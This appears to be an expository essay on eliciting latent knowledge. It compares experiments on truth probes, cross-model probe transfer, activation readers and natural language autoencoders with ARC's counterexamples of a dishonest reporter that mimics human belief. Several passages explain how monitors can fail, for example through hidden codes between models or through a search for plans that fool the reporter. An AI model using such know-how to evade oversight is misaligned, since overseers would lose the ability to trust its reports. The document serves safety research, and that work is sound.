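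A stricter limit lets a probe read only k units. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes earlier work that set k to 1 to find individual neurons with a single meaning. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved sparse probes from Pythia-70M to the larger Pythia-160M without retraining them. The probes worked reasonably well on most of the eight datasets, but those for code and language worked well only after retraining on the same features. None of this work compared truth with belief.

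One of ARC's counterexamples is a predictor that keeps a list of claims in no fixed order, which would defeat any reporter that always reads the same place. A linear probe always reads the same place with the same weights, yet it often works well on real language models, so present models are evidently more orderly than that predictor. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes for correct answers on several models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on science questions and 0.95 on a broad exam.

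Part of that order may come from the prompt. The probes read the activations just before the model answers a question, when having the relevant fact at that position helps it answer. A predictor of camera footage gets no question about the diamond, so the fact might stay wherever it was computed.

Mallen and colleagues ran a control experiment that is loosely comparable to random dropping. They drew ten million linear probes with random weights and used labelled data only to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". Directions that follow the truth and directions that follow the model's output were both fairly common. Random dropping works badly in this situation because most random subsets still contain what the dishonest reporter needs.

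### Moving a probe to another network

The penalty for working with many predictors is based on the assumption that an honest reporter works with few of them. Whether this holds for probes depends on how one represents the activations.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same width, so a probe trained on one can run on the other. Bakker and Louizos found that the probe does no better than chance on the other model. They then ran 300 fixed example questions, called anchors, through each model and described each activation vector by its angles to the anchors' vectors in the same model. A probe trained on these 300 angles in one model can run on any other model that has processed the same anchors, and it needs no labels from the new model.

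The table compares a probe trained on the model it reads with a frozen probe from another model. For each target, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that did best on the remaining models. Each row is an average over several target models.

| Task | Probe from the same model | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, broad exam (MMLU) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Correct answer, science questions (SciQ) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
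| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Whether a solution to a math problem will be correct | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Whether a reply is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Some transfers failed completely. Probes for correct math solutions transferred from other models scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.79. TruthfulQA probes from every other model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although its own probe was strong.

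Christiano and colleagues argued for the penalty partly because they expected a translator to fail once the predictor's variables were reordered. But reordering a network's activations leaves all the angles between them unchanged, so an anchored probe gives the same answers. This weakens the argument, because an honest reporter can be unaffected by the rearrangements that were supposed to make it fail. A penalty on the number of compatible predictors would then count against it as well as against the simulator.

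Even if a probe fits all twelve language models trained on similar text, the penalty would not necessarily fail. The penalty depends on the share of all possible predictors that the probe fits, and those twelve are a tiny, unrepresentative sample. The probe might fit only one in 2⁹⁰⁰ of the rest.

TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that people often answer wrongly, comes closest to separating truth from human belief, and transfer was weakest there. But the probes in the table were trained on TruthfulQA with correct labels, which already ruled out a probe for common beliefs. Training on one set of questions and testing on another would be more informative. Bakker and Louizos did this among their trivia sets, within a single model, and report an average of 0.87 over all directions of transfer. That average combines transfer from ordinary questions to misleading ones, which is the case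 of interest, with transfer in the other directions.

Transfer also bears on the idea of training reporters in sequence, in which each new predictor needs only a small update to the last reporter. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.95 on one with 70 billion, against 0.96 for a probe trained on the large model, so it needed almost no update. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) moved truth probes from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version. On statements about cities, they were right 95.8 percent of the time, against 95.9 percent for a probe trained on the tuned version. A third version was dropped because it did no better than random guessing on these datasets. ARC's counterexample to the sequence requires a model that suddenly reasons in a new way, and neither the larger Llama model nor the tuned Mistral model did so.

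### Whether a reading in words is about the model

Language models that read activations are closer to ARC's reporter, because they answer questions in ordinary language. They are also powerful enough to recover the input text from the activations and answer from their own knowledge, ignoring what they are meant to read. This shortcut, known as text inversion, is much like what a human simulator does with the footage.

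Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for privileged information in two ways. In the simpler test, they gave the question and the original text to a model that saw no activations. On six kinds of factual question about Llama-3.1-8B, that model averaged 64 percent correct. The better of two activation readers also got 64 percent, and the other got 38 percent.

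For the stricter test, they fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people to teach it facts the readers could not know. When the attributes were completely fictional, both readers got every question wrong. When the attributes were real but shuffled among the people, a reader's answers agreed better with the unshuffled attributes, which it could guess from the names, than with what the target had learned. Then they reversed the setup and taught the fictional facts only to the reader. A faithful reader would have scored zero, because the target had never encountered those facts, but the readers answered correctly 12 to 50 percent of the time.

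*Activation Oracles* introduced readers trained on a wide mix of tasks. These readers recovered facts and harmful tendencies that had been fine-tuned into a model, even when the input text did not mention them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released Qwen3 versions on unfamiliar problems and found that their answers were often vague, or confidently wrong when pressed for detail. It attributed many of the apparent successes to text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) added a test that gives the reader the same tokens preceded by different contexts and checks whether its answers change, and reported a marked improvement on this test.

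The cleanest evidence against text inversion comes from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which three fine-tuned copies of one model each concealed a different word. The prompt was the same for all three, but the reader, trained only on the original model, gave a different answer for each, which it could not have done by reconstructing the text. The experiment tests only whether the reader uses the activations, with a concealed word that an experimenter can check. It does not establish what the reader would report where the predictor's knowledge and a person's belief differ.

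If readings are specific to a model, a model should also be the best reader of itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained several models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B's activations respond to. On a scale where 100 means the description predicts the activations perfectly, Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 49.7 on ordinary activations, Qwen3-8B scored 21.1, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8 even after a step that aligned its activations with the target's. Copying the description of the most similar training example scored 38.9.

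But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own coordinates, while any other reader has to learn a conversion. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a single Qwen3-4B reader recovered a good deal from Llama and Gemma models once it had such a conversion, though most models still read themselves better. When the task was to predict behavior instead of describing activations, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other as well as themselves after the same training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed.

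A comparison in the work on invented biographies is more telling for the penalty on compatible predictors. The better reader, which a text-only model had matched, answered 41 to 84 percent of the factual questions correctly when it read its own kind of model. A Ministral reader trained the same way on Llama's activations got 0 to 20 percent. The reader was therefore highly specific to one predictor, yet on these questions it reported nothing that one could not get from the input. It was specific without being honest, even though no one had designed a simulator that memorizes its predictor.

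### Explanations that have to be useful

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation vector in English and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The description has to contain enough information for the second model to do this, which resembles the contest proposals that reward answers for being useful to another model. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions contain false claims about the input at a rate that does not fall with training.

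*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft that covers a single released model, tests whether the rebuilding model can tell a true description of an activation from a wrong one. The rebuilding model ranked the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2 percent of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points).

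The draft also checked for hidden codes, which were why ARC rejected rewards for usefulness. If the two models had agreed on a private meaning for some phrases, rewriting by an uninvolved model should have destroyed it. Rewriting moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1 percent as far as swapping in a description of another activation would have, so the false details were not a code, at least in this case.

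Denamganaï notes that anyone who labels a description of an activation as true "either solves the ELK problem or assumes it away". His test avoids this by using only claims that can be checked against the conversation. It therefore leaves out claims about what the model plans or knows, the claims for which an owner would need a reporter.

### Smooth probes and consistent ones

No probe or reporter trained with an explicit continuity constraint has come to light. But the usual probes are smooth to some degree already. For a linear probe with weights w, the score changes between two latent states by at most

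|w·z − w·z′| ≤ ‖w‖ × d(z, z′)

so the length of w is the largest slope the continuity penalty could find. Weight decay, a standard term that keeps w short, is therefore a mild continuity penalty. *Truth Forest* (2023) used it on a set of truth probes, together with a term that keeps the probes at right angles to one another, and Mallen and colleagues used a fixed amount in their logistic regression. In both cases the purpose was ordinary accuracy. To test the idea, one would have to raise the weight decay step by step and record whether the probe moves toward the truth or toward a rival answer.

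Some probes require almost the reverse of smoothness. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, so two inputs that differ by a single answer word must get opposite answers. It uses labels only to decide which end of the scale means "true". In the experiments on quirky models, this method and a related one rarely followed the model's wrong output, even in late layers, where supervised probes sometimes did. This is the clearest case of a constraint on the answers, rather than the choice of layer, steering a probe toward the truth.

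In the hardest test, the two methods recovered 54 percent of the gap, compared with 75 percent for the best supervised probe. When Mallen and colleagues trained the methods on all the questions, including Bob's, the figures fell to 15 and 36 percent. With more varied prompt wording, contrast-consistent search on Mistral-7B dropped from 67 percent to about zero. The probabilities a person assigns to a statement and its negation also add up to one, so the constraint does not favor the truth over what a person would believe.

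### Good results and the worst case

ARC's counterexamples are claims that some possible predictor, with some training set, would make training favor a dishonest reporter. Experiments on particular networks cannot refute such claims. If all 96 quirky models had yielded honest probes and were independent draws from one population, a 3 percent failure rate in that population would still produce this result about one time in twenty. In fact the 96 came from eight base models, and a predictor far beyond human ability would not belong to the same population.

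Even a low failure rate can matter a great deal when something searches for failures. If one plan in 10,000 fooled a reporter, a test on 1,000 random plans would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. A search through a million plans would find about 100 such plans, and it would choose one if they produced the best-looking footage. The experiments above mostly used fixed test sets, with no search for questions the probe gets wrong.

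Experimenters also need to know the right answers to score the probes, so Mallen and colleagues could not use questions that defeat human experts. They used the hardest quarter of ordinary questions as a substitute. The share of the gap that the probes recovered rose with the capability of the base model, which is encouraging, but several of ARC's counterexamples apply only when translation is much more complex than anything in these models.

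The counterexamples are not predictions about real networks. Training produces the stop-early reporter, for example, only if the training set rewards its shortcut often enough and the optimizer finds it. ARC's rules let the breaker assume both conditions, but experiments can check whether they hold for a given network. Some evidence already favors the penalties. Current models represent many answers as fixed directions, unlike the counterexample's predictor, which stores a list of claims. Probes also sometimes get the wrong answer from late layers.

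The quirky models could support a more direct test, because several of Bob's rules are crude. On one dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, Bob answers by checking for words such as "not" or "never". A network can presumably detect those words several layers before it has compared the meanings of the two sentences. If probes were trained only on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer, the labels would fit both the truth and Bob's belief, and the belief would probably be readable first. A preference for early layers might then select the belief, as the robber's case predicts, or the truth might be readable just as early. Either result would replace an assumption in the arguments on paper with a measurement.
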